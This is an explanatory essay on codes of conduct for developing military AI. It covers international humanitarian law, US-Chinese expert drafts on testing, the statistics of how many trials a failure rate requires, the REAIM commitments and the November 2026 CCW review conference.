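# Codes of conduct for developing military AI responsibly

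## What a development code for military AI is meant to do

A code of conduct for military AI is a written set of expectations for the states, companies and researchers that build AI for armed forces. Most codes are voluntary and carry no legal penalty. A development code covers the period before an armed force fields a system: deciding whether to start a project, choosing data and models, protecting both against attack, and testing the system before approval. These codes are meant to prevent errors that kill civilians and to slow the spread of dangerous capabilities to more states and to armed groups. International law already limits how armed forces may use any weapon, but no treaty deals specifically with military AI.

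### What counts as military AI

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, takes a broad view of military AI. Its *Frequently asked questions* (2026) covers autonomous weapons, decision-support systems, cyber operations, logistics, surveillance and intelligence analysis. Most of the argument about codes concerns the first two.

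An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Some loitering munitions, which are small aircraft with warheads, work this way. They circle over an area until their sensors detect something that matches a "target profile", a stored description such as the shape, heat or radar signature of a type of vehicle, and then dive at it. The operator chooses the area and the profile but does not know which vehicle will trigger the strike, or exactly when. This kind of autonomy does not require AI. Warships carry systems that detect and engage incoming missiles by themselves, and the ICRC points out that air defences generally run on simple rule-based software. AI is involved when a model that has learned from examples matches the sensor data to the target profile.

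A decision-support system is software that analyses data and makes recommendations, such as which targets to attack, while a person makes the decision. The ICRC regards such systems as potentially helpful when they collect online information about where civilians are, or recommend the means of attack likely to harm the fewest of them. A planner still has to order the strike, but how much difference this makes depends on the planner, because people under time pressure tend to over-trust a machine's recommendations (automation bias).

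The model inside either system may be narrow or general. A developer who wants software to recognise one class of submarine can collect and label sonar recordings, train a model on them and measure how often it errs at that task. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, such as a language model, that a company has trained on a vast body of text or images for no particular use. A military developer then adapts it, often by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller, specialised set of data. This saves the developer years of work, but somebody else chose the original training data, and nobody designed the model's original behaviour for war. Its answers are also so open-ended that "error rate" has no obvious meaning.

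### Three rules of war and the design choices that bear on them

International humanitarian law (IHL) limits how parties to a conflict fight, mainly by protecting civilians. Three of its rules matter most to a designer.

Distinction requires attackers to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. It also protects soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. The target profile is the design choice that most directly affects distinction. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) contrasts two profiles. A weapon that responds to the signature of an enemy submarine is unlikely to strike a merchant ship, and the submarine is always a military objective. A weapon that responds to a type of utility truck that enemy soldiers have borrowed may well strike the same type of truck carrying fleeing families, and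 even the right truck is a lawful target only while the soldiers are using it. Profiles of people are worse still, because a soldier who puts down a rifle and raises both hands can look much like one about to fire it to a sensor.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The law has no formula for "excessive", but in the ICRC's reading, attackers must count all reasonably foreseeable harm to civilians, direct or indirect, with no cut-off in time or distance. An engineer who decides what a tool for estimating civilian harm will count is therefore making a choice with legal implications. If the tool counts only people inside the blast radius, it will give a low estimate for a strike on an electricity substation that leaves a hospital without power.

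The rule of precautions in attack requires those who plan or decide on an attack to take feasible steps to spare civilians: verify the target, choose means that do less harm, and call the attack off if the target turns out to be protected. The obvious design decision for developers is whether to include a way to stop an attack. The defensive systems on ships let a human supervisor cancel or suspend an engagement, but a commander, however careful, cannot call off a munition that has no data link after launch.

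The law also prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, meaning those that cannot be aimed at a specific military objective or whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. The ICRC argues that this already outlaws some designs. In its view, firing a weapon whose behaviour users cannot understand, predict or explain is "tantamount to blind firing", and it is particularly suspicious of weapons whose learned behaviour can change after activation. Many states would draw the line elsewhere, but if the ICRC is right, a developer's design choices can make a weapon unlawful before anyone uses it.

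### Why the codes start with development

The duties above fall on commanders. In the ICRC's view, the user of an autonomous weapon must be satisfied, when activating it, that every strike it could carry out would be lawful, anywhere and at any time the weapon is active. To judge this, a commander needs to know the weapon's sensors, its target profile and how it can fail, and developers have determined most of this before the weapon is activated.

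Developers choose the training data, which the ICRC says "ultimately define the way the systems function". A model that has learned to recognise tanks from summer footage of open country may do badly in a snow-covered town, and the operator may see no sign of this on the screen.

Developers set the error threshold, which is typically the score an object must reach before the software flags it as a target. Suppose that 1,000 vehicles pass through an area, of which 20 carry troops and the rest are civilian. A classifier that catches 95 per cent of the troop carriers and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the civilian vehicles will flag 19 troop carriers and 49 civilian vehicles. With a higher threshold, the same classifier might catch 14 troop carriers and wrongly flag 5 civilian vehicles. These figures are invented, but the trade-off is general. Where civilians far outnumber soldiers, a system that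 is "95 per cent accurate" can be wrong about most of the targets it proposes.

Developers also decide what the interface shows. A user is likely to respond differently to a red box marked "target" than to a screen that shows the evidence, its age and the chance of error. The ICRC's 16 preliminary recommendations on decision-support systems include one that users should be able to challenge the output, which they can do only if the designer has given them the information they need.

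Good development has limits, though, that matter for judging the codes. In war, an enemy deliberately feeds false signals to sensors and tampers with data, so test-range results overstate how well a system will perform. The ICRC also warns that decision-support software cannot fix an unlawful targeting policy. It will repeat the policy's errors faster and on a larger scale. A system developed under an excellent code can still be used in an unlawful campaign.

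### Four requirements

Four demands recur in the codes and rules on development, and they serve here as the measure of each case.

Early attention to safety and proliferation means that developers ask, before they commit money and staff, what harm the system could do if it fails and who else could obtain it. Proliferation is the spread of a military capability to more states or to armed groups. The ICRC notes that autonomous weapons can be fairly cheap and easy to build. Once a design or model is in circulation, its maker can do little to recall it, so this requirement is effective only at the start. A developer who meets it should be able to show a decision that the assessment changed, such as dropping a feature or withholding a release.

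A code that calls for scrutiny of foundation models requires developers to examine another organisation's model before building on it. They can usefully ask what data the model was trained on, what uses its licence and the company's usage policy allow or forbid, and how it behaves after fine-tuning. Open-weight models, whose makers publish the trained parameters, are easier to inspect, but anyone can run and alter them, which conflicts with the aim of limiting proliferation.

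Cybersecurity covers attacks on the system and theft of it. An attacker who corrupts the training data, a technique called data poisoning, can make the finished model behave wrongly, perhaps only in circumstances the attacker chooses. An attacker who copies the model's weights gains its capability without paying to develop it. The cybersecurity requirement therefore applies to data suppliers and to every later update.

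Test and certification is the most familiar of the four and the easiest to satisfy on paper. Testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) is the work of showing that a system meets its specification and suits its intended use. Certification is a formal finding by an authorized body that a system meets stated requirements for a stated use. Both should reduce error and breaches of IHL. Whether they do depends on who sets the requirements, whether the test conditions resemble those of the war in which the system is used, and whether the certifier can refuse approval. Legal review, a state's examination of whether it could lawfully use a new weapon, is a separate duty under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty.

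### Who must comply, and what follows a breach

The same sentence, "developers shall test the system before use", has very different weight depending on the document that contains it.

| Kind of instrument | Whom it binds | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | States that have joined it | The state answers under international law and owes reparation; individuals may face prosecution for war crimes. Enforcement is uneven. |
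| Political commitment | Nobody in law; governments endorse it publicly | Criticism from other governments, the press and voters |
| Ministry rule | The ministry's own staff, and suppliers through its purchasing | Refusal of approval, loss of funds, discipline. The ministry can also waive or rewrite the rule. |
| Contract term | The parties to the contract | Termination, damages or a court order |
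| Voluntary code | Nobody in law; developers choose to adopt it | Loss of reputation, or at most exclusion from the body that runs the code |

The categories overlap. A court may enforce a voluntary code once a ministry copies it into its purchasing rules, or a usage policy once a company writes it into a contract. States have also made political commitments, chiefly in the texts from the REAIM summits on responsible military AI.

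Military AI development relies heavily on voluntary codes, partly because binding rules often do not reach developers. IHL binds the parties to a conflict, and a company that trains a model in peacetime is not normally one of them. Defence ministry rules apply only within their own country and are often hard to see from outside. Gerald Mako of the Cambridge Central Asia Forum, in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), observes that China discloses very little about its weapons reviews and that other major powers are not much more open, which leaves compliance mostly to national self-assessment. A voluntary code can apply to a laboratory in any country, cover software that is not a weapon, and be published within months. It also gives companies some guidance on the risk that their own infrastructure can become a lawful military target if it makes an effective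 contribution to one side's military action and its destruction would offer the other side a definite advantage.

The remaining reason is that states have not agreed on anything stronger, as they demonstrated in Geneva in November 2026.

### The November 2026 review conference

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols, including a 1995 ban on blinding lasers. It has 128 states parties, which decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. A group of governmental experts has worked on lethal autonomous weapons under the convention. Its earlier mandate was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (UN, 2025). The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026 and passed it to the convention's Seventh Review Conference, which opened on 16 November.

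Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that, early in the week, a clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening its operative parts were all in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed wording. On Friday it became a "framework protocol", a term nobody in the room seemed able to explain. At about two on Saturday morning the text still contained "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three both were gone, and states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Løvold plainly favours a treaty, but the legal news service Jurist describes the same result: the expert group will draft the text in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

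The United States preferred non-binding norms to treaty prohibitions. Russia held that existing IHL already governs autonomous technology and that any deliberations must balance humanitarian concerns against the defence interests of states. It also raised procedural objections. According to Løvold, Russia's head of delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to accept "negotiations" of any kind.

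Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. They argued that the existing laws of war were not written with automated targeting in mind. Counts of their supporters vary with the question asked. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots recorded 98 states at the conference that backed a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, while *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) gives the group's worldwide figure as 130 in favour and about a dozen against. In a UN General Assembly committee, where a majority is enough, 156 states had voted in November 2025 for a resolution urging the experts to complete their work. The United States and Russia voted against it.

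China abstained in that vote, and its position fits neither camp. It supports a binding instrument "when conditions are ripe", but would ban only weapons that combine five traits: lethality, full autonomy with no possibility of intervention, no means of termination, indiscriminate effects and uncontrolled evolution. Mako objects that a weapon with only four of these traits would escape the ban, even if it were very bad at telling soldiers from civilians.

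The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". It wants a treaty that prohibits unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and that limits all others by type of target, area, duration, scale and situation of use. The ICRC and Russia agree that existing IHL applies in full, but disagree about whether its general rules are specific enough to guide the people who design and use these weapons. The ICRC thinks they are not, and cites the ban on blinding lasers as evidence that states do best to act before a weapon is in wide use. This is a reasonable argument from precedent, but loitering munitions are already in service, whereas blinding lasers were not when they were banned.

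Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward". The claim has some merit, because the experts now have to draft an instrument, whereas previously they only had to list its possible elements. The instrument may even cover development. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) shows that the experts' draft already contained measures to prevent harm throughout a weapon's life cycle, from planning to retirement. Human Rights Watch objected to wording that separated those measures from states' legal obligations, since weapons reviews are a legal duty for many states.

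Even so, a protocol adopted in 2028 would bind only the states that chose to join it, and its scope would be narrow. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' working draft, describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. That description excludes software that proposes a target and waits for a person to approve it, as well as the foundation model the software is built on.

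## Codes drafted by Chinese, American and other experts

Since the late 2010s, academics and retired officials from some of the countries at the Geneva conference have been meeting to see whether they could write rules for military AI that rivals would accept. Unlike the Geneva delegates, they do not represent governments. Diplomats call this track 2 dialogue. The experts talk in private and then tell officials what they agreed on, but their agreements do not bind any state. Their drafts are broader than the Geneva text in one respect, because they cover decision-support software as well as autonomous weapons.

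### The Humanitarian Dialogue draft code

One such draft is the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue's *Code of Conduct on AI-enabled military systems*. The Centre, a Geneva organisation that mediates in armed conflicts, consulted experts from China, the United States, Europe and Latin America for two years, in person and online. They were academics and former officials with backgrounds in the armed forces, diplomacy, intelligence, weapons design and law. Some had taken part in UN meetings on autonomous weapons, and the Centre wanted them to set aside their countries' public positions. It hoped that discreet talks could identify limits before AI-enabled systems became too common for limits to be practical.

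The drafting probably took place around 2020. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, joined a series of US-Chinese talks at about that time. He recalled in DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) that participants were then working on shared definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons, which fits the subject and timing of the Centre's draft.

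Definitions took up much of the effort. Shanahan said the two sides understood "lethal autonomous weapons systems" differently and talked past each other until both wrote down their definitions. Where an American wrote "system", the Chinese text might have a word that translated back as "platform". The difference matters in a code because a limit on platforms might cover only the aircraft or vehicle, while a limit on systems would also cover the software that selects its targets.

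The experts agreed that "considering restrictions" like those in the draft could make military AI safer and reduce the likelihood of accidental use or escalation, but they did not jointly recommend that any government accept the restrictions. The consultation's scope was more ambitious, covering weapons "and related military systems with significant AI components".

### The Chinese draft principles of 2022

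In November 2022 the Defense AI and Arms Control Network, a Chinese expert group, circulated its *Principles on Military Artificial Intelligence* for comment. The 15 principles cover a system's whole life cycle, starting with design, research and development, and several concern choices that only a developer can make. The group wants systems to be safe and secure, and their decisions to be understandable to people. It asks developers to reduce bias in data and algorithms and to design the interaction so that it does not overload the operator. It also wants strict technical and ethical assessments and a way to trace who was responsible.

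The twelfth principle reads, in full, "Prevent the proliferation of AI weapons." Expert codes rarely mention proliferation, but this principle is too brief to guide a developer. It could forbid selling an autonomous drone to an ally, publishing a model's weights, or only arming militias, so a laboratory could not tell from it whether to release a model.

A similar problem affects the fourth principle, which forbids the use of lethal autonomous weapons. On a plain reading, this goes much further than the position of the Chinese government, which would ban only weapons that combine five extreme traits. But the group does not define "lethal autonomous weapons", and under the government's definition the principle would prohibit almost nothing. The first principle, that military AI should serve national defence and not aggression, has an older problem, since states generally describe their own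 wars as defensive.

### Why the talks turned to testing

The US-Chinese group that Shanahan had joined moved on from definitions to testing. A former senior US official who took part told DefenseScoop, speaking anonymously, that the Chinese side had arrived wanting to discuss broad principles. The Americans used role-play to argue that principles were not enough. In one exercise, a weapon from one invented country, "Green-Land", hits an aircraft from another, "Blue-Land", and kills the pilot. An error in the algorithm caused the strike, but Blue-Land has no reason to believe that, and in a tense period it will probably assume that the attack was deliberate.

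Green-Land can make its case only if it had safety standards in place beforehand and was somewhat open about how it prepared its systems. A record of testing therefore helps the country that owns the weapon, even if that country cares little about the pilot. The official thought this argument persuaded the Chinese participants to discuss details. This account comes only from the American side, and the Chinese experts may remember the exchange differently.

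Testing also appealed to rivals for other reasons. No armed force wants a weapon that does something its commanders did not intend, and both sides can improve their testing without giving up a capability. The experts could also discuss testing without settling what counts as an autonomous weapon. Engineers in both countries have tested hardware and software for decades and share much of the vocabulary.

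Chinese and American AI policy documents also show shared concerns. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 government and company documents from the two countries in their original languages. It found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy, and the shared concerns included unreliable systems. This is limited evidence of agreement on military AI, because the documents mostly concern civilian AI, about two-thirds are Chinese, and an important American one, President Biden's 2023 executive order, has since been rescinded.

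The group agreed that systems should be reliable, but not on how reliable they should be. When they discussed acceptable error rates, a Chinese official proposed "a 75% safety level". The Americans asked whether he would accept a 25 per cent risk of an accident, and he answered, "Yeah, what's the cost of that? One dead American?" The American who told the story acknowledged that the official may have been joking.

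### The 22 model practices

The talks on testing produced a white paper in December 2024. *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), a summary from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, credits the paper to American, Indian, European and Chinese experts who had worked on it for nearly two years. Earlier meetings had also included participants from Russia. The full list, *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV*, has 22 entries in three groups: design and development; deployment; and standards, incidents and confidence-building.

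The drafters' first recommendation for the design stage is that testers gather data under conditions as close as possible to real operations. They accept that this is difficult, because an armed force has few chances to record enemy equipment and the enemy will try to prevent it. A navy may have months of sonar recordings of its own submarines but only a few hours of other countries'. Synthetic data can fill gaps, provided developers keep track of where all the data came from, who has held it and how good it is.

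The drafters then want testing to continue throughout the system's life, including before deployment, after deployment, and before every redeployment to a different operational environment. An army that had tested a vehicle detector in a desert would have to test it again before sending it to a northern forest. This is probably the most expensive requirement. The drafters soften it by allowing later rounds to differ "in depth and breadth" from the first. They set no minimum, so a commander in a hurry could comply with very little testing.

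In a separate entry on language models, the drafters say testers should pay special attention to how developers adapt them through fine-tuning, training on people's ratings of the model's answers, and retrieval, in which the software looks up documents and passes them to the model along with the question. Each method can introduce errors that the original model did not make. In critical decision-support and weapon control systems, the drafters want errors "confined within negligible limits", and the developer must specify those limits and assess them during testing. This requirement is the closest thing in the list to a pass mark, but the CNAS summary omits it.

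Under two other entries on design, testers should find out whether operators can really supervise the system in operational conditions, given the risk of automation bias. Testers should also produce the evidence that a state needs for its legal review, which a single accuracy figure would not provide.

At the deployment stage, the drafters focus on testing the whole system, including its links to existing equipment. A classifier that works well alone may fail when an older radar feeds it data in an unexpected format. The drafters also want red teams, which attack the design and its assumptions, to look for errors nobody anticipated. Systems that keep learning in the field need particular care because they may drift into states no tester has seen and give an enemy a way to influence what they learn.

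The last group is mostly addressed to governments, and its most original entry proposes standards for investigating accidents, or "high consequence incidents", in exercises or operations. States would have to settle how serious an event must be to trigger an investigation, what secret information investigators may see, how the owner must fix the fault, and how much to publish. The anonymous official thought such standards could be practical and could make weapons safer. China would not invite the US National Transportation Safety Board to examine one of its accidents, the official told DefenseScoop, and the United States would be no more welcoming. Each side still wants to know that the other will find the cause and keep the weapon out of service until the fault is fixed. The drafters leave open the question that matters most for trust, whether anyone outside the country concerned should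 take part.

The last item on the list is the precautionary principle, under which states should respond to disputed or unknown effects with "caution, pause, and review" until they have more experience with AI-enabled systems. If states took this seriously, they would stop many current projects. The drafters do not say who could order a pause or what findings would require one.

### How many tests "negligible" requires

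The drafters do not put a figure on "negligible". Whatever figure a developer chooses, elementary statistics sets a minimum number of tests. Suppose that a system fails in a fraction *p* of cases. If the trials are independent of each other, the chance that it gets through *n* trials without a single failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers who want 95 per cent confidence that the true failure rate is below *p* must run enough trials to bring that chance down to 5 per cent:

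(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, and therefore *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

For small values of *p*, this is roughly 3 divided by *p*. If one trial fails, the testers need more trials to support the same conclusion.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 4 | 11 | 18 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 47,400 |

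The "75% safety level" would take 11 trials without a failure, or one morning's work. The bottom row would take 29,956. If an expert needs five minutes to judge whether a language model's answer about a target is correct, checking that many answers will take about 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work. Even a low failure rate may matter in use. A headquarters that asks a system 500 questions a day will get a wrong answer every other day on average if the system's failure rate is 1 in 1,000.

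A strict test also rejects some good systems. A model with a true failure rate of one in 10,000, ten times better than the standard, has about a 74 per cent chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure. In the other 26 per cent of cases, its developer would have to extend the test or explain the result. Developers under pressure will be tempted to classify the failure as a fault in the test.

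The formula assumes that the trials are independent, and tests of language models can easily break this assumption. If testers put 100 battlefield scenarios to a model in 30 different wordings each, they get 3,000 answers. If those answers were independent and contained no failures, they would rule out failure rates above about 1 in 1,000. But if the model tends to get a scenario either right or wrong regardless of the wording, the 3,000 answers provide little more information than 100 trials, and 100 trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 3 in 100.

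The result also holds only for the conditions the testers sampled. Suppose a system fails once in 10,000 cases in clear weather and once in 20 in fog, but the testers tested it only in clear weather. If a tenth of its real use is in fog, it will fail about once in 200 cases, fifty times as often as the tests suggested. The US Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) acknowledges that components whose workings nobody can inspect have unknown performance in scenarios nobody has tested. Wallin (2025), a defence researcher at CNAS, adds that technical measures of a system's performance may not correlate directly with how well it performs in operations.

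A system that fails in one of 10,000 random cases may fail far more often against an adversary, who will not choose cases at random. An enemy who discovers a paint pattern that makes a tank look like a bus will put it on every tank. If a language model retrieves documents, an enemy may only need to plant a misleading file where the software will find it. Red teams look for such weaknesses, and developers can repair the ones they find. However, a red team that finds nothing has not measured the failure rate, because the result depends on how skilled its members were and how long they looked.

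A model retrained on new data is statistically a new model. The earlier clean trials provide little evidence about it, so the count starts again unless the developer can show that the relevant behaviour has not changed. Rerunning the old test set takes little effort and catches some damage, but developers who see the same questions after every update will start to fit the model to them, deliberately or not. A system that learns continuously in the field never stays the same long enough to complete 2,995 trials.

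Simulation looks like a practical way to test military AI, because a computer can run a million engagements overnight. The US Department of Defense says that comprehensive testing and fixed configurations are unrealistic for AI, and its test office is exploring greater reliance on modelling and simulation. Under the 22 practices, simulation is acceptable if test plans specify how closely it must match reality and how to check that it does.

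That check limits what testers can prove by simulation. If they run 299 live trials and the simulator predicts every outcome correctly, they can be 95 per cent confident that it is wrong in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. Even if the system then survives a million simulated engagements, its real failure rate could still be close to 1 in 100, because the failures might all be among the cases the simulator gets wrong. The testers could have established the same limit with 299 successful live trials and no simulator.

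Simulation is good at finding failures. Testers can try events that are too rare or too dangerous to stage, such as a crowd running into the path of a strike, and can vary the weather, the sensor noise and the enemy's behaviour one at a time. The developer can then try to reproduce each simulated failure in a live trial, and so use scarce live trials to test the conditions where the system is weakest. For a developer who takes "negligible" seriously, finding failures is a better use of the simulator than producing a headline figure from a million runs.

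### What the practices leave out

The 22 practices set no limits on proliferation. A company could follow all of them and then sell the finished system to any buyer, or publish its weights. Sweijs and Romansky (2024), in *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain*, argue for norms that cover every stage from production through proliferation to deployment and use.

The omission was probably necessary for agreement. When Washington and Beijing discuss who may obtain military AI, they soon turn to American export controls on advanced chips, on which compromise was unlikely. The two countries share an interest in keeping dangerous capabilities from terrorists, and Siddiqui and colleagues suggest talks on that narrower subject. The track 2 group had already chosen it as a next theme in 2024, with a focus on generative AI and chemical or biological weapons.

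The list only partly covers scrutiny of foundation models. Its entry on language models deals with how the adapted system behaves, but does not require a developer to check what the original company's licence permits or to reject a model whose origins are unclear. On security, the drafters mention the custody of data and the risk of cyberattack on systems that keep learning, but not the theft of a finished model. The list is strongest on testing, but no entry gives an independent body the power to refuse approval.

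It would also be hard to know whether anyone complied. According to Sweijs and Romansky, norms spread when key states find them acceptable, others can verify compliance and breaches have consequences. The practices meet the first condition well but do badly on the other two, because armed forces keep their test results secret. The drafters urge states to publish their procedures, their criteria for rigorous testing and their standards for legal review, where national security allows. Publication would help, but it would not show that anyone followed the procedures. Sweijs and Romansky warn of "norm signalling", in which a state professes a norm for the sake of its reputation but carries on as before.

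### Whether governments have taken them up

No government appears to have adopted either the Humanitarian Dialogue code or the 22 practices. However, the American participants met Pentagon staff before the May 2024 meeting in Thailand, where they hoped to finalise the testing standards, and planned to report back afterwards. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, took effect on 9 December 2024, in the same month as the white paper. Such a manual takes a long time to write, so the timing is weak evidence of influence in either direction.

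The anonymous participant went further and said that without earlier track 2 talks, AI would probably not have been on the agenda when Presidents Biden and Xi met in November 2023. This is plausible because officials rarely propose a subject to their leaders that nobody has explored, though people who spend years on such talks have an interest in believing it.

Official contacts have since moved towards similar topics, though for advanced AI in general rather than weapons. After the summit of May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a protocol on best practices to keep models away from non-state actors, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). In November he told an audience in New York that the two countries expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. They had also agreed on a direct channel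 for warning each other of serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The track 2 experts had agreed most on testing and incidents. Both governments have avoided joint texts on military AI, and Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* describes how both stayed out of a declaration at a REAIM summit.

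The Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing has run a parallel series of unofficial US-Chinese talks with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, since October 2019. The thirteenth round, in Dubai in November 2025, covered how to sort AI risks into tiers and what each side means by "loss of control", according to CISS's notice of the meeting (2025).

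CISS and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue also held four China-Europe meetings in 2024 and 2025. In one scenario, decision-support software misidentifies a civilian ship as a military one, and the countries involved have no agreed way to tell each other what went wrong. The participants concluded that armed forces should slow some AI-assisted decisions to leave time for human judgement. CISS's *Summary and Key Outcomes* (2026) recommends inviting defence and foreign ministry representatives to future rounds as observers. That would bring the experts' work closer to the people who could adopt it, but would somewhat reduce the freedom from official positions that made the drafts possible.

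Armed forces are adopting AI without waiting for agreed test standards. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN discussions in Geneva in June 2026, warns that they are adopting it faster than they are testing and evaluating it.

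## The REAIM commitments and the 2023 Political Declaration

Since February 2023, governments have made political commitments in four documents about how they develop military AI. None is legally binding. Three come from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started and which companies, academics and campaigners also attend. The other is the United States' 2023 Political Declaration.

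### From The Hague to A Coruña

At the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023, governments endorsed a Call to Action that described the opportunities and risks of military AI in general terms. The United States launched its own text there. The final version of the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023) lists ten measures, several of which are concrete enough for engineers to check. States should give each military AI capability "explicit, well-defined uses" and test its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses throughout its life cycle. If a system keeps learning in service, they should check that its critical safety features have not degraded. Their own defence staff should be able to audit each system's data sources and design procedures, and operators should be able to disengage or deactivate a system that misbehaves. None of the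 ten measures addresses the spread of the technology to others.

The number of endorsing states had reached 47 by mid-November 2023 (Vergun, *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*) and roughly 60 a year later (Liivoja, 2025, *Principles of Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence and Applicable International Law*).

The second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, produced REAIM's *Blueprint for Action*. It was weaker than the American text on testing, because states committed themselves only to "further discussions" on test protocols, accreditation and similar measures. It was stronger on proliferation. The endorsing states stressed the need to keep AI from contributing to the spread of weapons of mass destruction, and the importance of "robust control and security measures to prevent irresponsible actors from acquiring" harmful military AI. They did not define "irresponsible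 actors", and added that such controls should not undermine fair access to the civilian benefits of AI.

The Netherlands and South Korea then took the subject to the UN General Assembly, where they sponsored Resolution 79/239. It passed in December 2024 with 159 votes in favour and led the Secretary-General to collect states' views on military AI. A year later, Resolution 80/58 called for three days of informal talks, which took place in Geneva in June 2026. The third REAIM summit met in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026 and aimed to turn the principles of the first two into practice.

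### The wording of the Pathways to Action

REAIM's *Pathways to Action* (2026), the A Coruña text, has 28 numbered paragraphs. All its recommendations fall under a clause in the seventh, in which the endorsing states "invite all stakeholders, as applicable" to carry them out. Strictly speaking, the states promised nothing and only invited themselves, companies, universities and civil society to act. This wording is odd in paragraph 8, where states invite each other to comply with international law, which already binds them.

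Paragraph 9 introduces the idea of "responsible by design", which means that developers should build the principles of responsible use into a system from "the earliest planning stages" through to decommissioning. This is the only recommendation that clearly applies before a project begins, and it is not qualified by "where appropriate". But nobody could tell whether a state had followed it, since a ministry that holds an ethics workshop in the first month has arguably integrated the principles. It would be easier to check whether the ministry had given a written assessment of possible harms to someone with the power to cancel the project. Paragraph 14 comes close to this, but states need only "consider" risk assessments, and only "prior to deployment", by which time the ministry has spent most of the money.

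Paragraph 15, on testing, is the most important for developers. States should "promote" TEVV and write it into their policies, doctrine and procurement. TEVV should include "qualification and/or certification, where appropriate", and the stringency of the requirements should depend on the benefits and risks that the state expects from the system. In engineering, qualification usually means showing through tests that a design meets its requirements, and the manufacturer or the buyer can run those tests. Certification requires an authorised body. The words "and/or" allow a state to choose qualification alone, and "where appropriate" allows it to skip both. The reference to benefits is also unfortunate, because a general who wants a system can argue that its benefits justify less stringent testing.

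The same paragraph ends with the better idea that states should associate each system with "defined use cases for which they have been tested and validated". On a natural reading, "where appropriate" does not apply to this part. Suppose an army validates an image classifier for finding artillery in open farmland. If the approval names that use, a commander who wants to look for vehicles in a city knows that nobody has tested the classifier for that. The testers would have grounds to object to the new use, though the drafters did not forbid it.

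This works less well for foundation models. A staff officer might use one language model to summarise reports in the morning and to rank possible targets in the afternoon. The ministry can list the permitted tasks and block the rest, or it can define the use case as "staff support", which covers nearly everything. The Pathways give no guidance on this choice and do not mention foundation models, although paragraph 11 raises the possibility that artificial general intelligence, or even superintelligence, will outpace methods of assurance.

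Paragraph 16 uses a firmer verb: states should "conduct" legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons, means and methods of warfare, "consistent with applicable international legal obligations and relevant national laws and procedures". For a party to Additional Protocol I, this repeats an existing duty. Pakistan and Turkey have endorsed the Pathways but have not joined the protocol, so the qualifier largely leaves them with whatever procedures they already have.

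Under paragraph 17, states should "strengthen measures" to protect data against compromise, poisoning and other manipulation. Ermert (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reported that a representative of Spain's National Cryptologic Centre warned at the summit that poisoned data sets could lead to false intelligence. The paragraph does not qualify this commitment with "where appropriate", but "strengthen" sets no minimum, so a state with very poor security could comply by improving it slightly. The paragraph also covers only data. The drafters did not mention the theft of models, such as an intruder copying a finished model's weights.

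The firmest wording is in paragraph 18, under which states should maintain audit trails and documentation across the life cycle, with mechanisms for reporting incidents. The provision has no qualifier, but it does not specify who should receive the reports, so a regiment that reports a malfunction to its own procurement office has complied. Other countries might learn of the malfunction through the confidence-building measures in paragraph 23, but these are voluntary, and states share information only "where consistent with national security".

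The Pathways contain no commitment on the spread of military AI. They drop the Seoul language on irresponsible actors and the sentence on weapons of mass destruction, and they mention terrorist groups only as people who might tamper with data. Paragraph 24 even supports wider access, since it promotes "technology cooperation" and help for developing countries that want to build their capacity.

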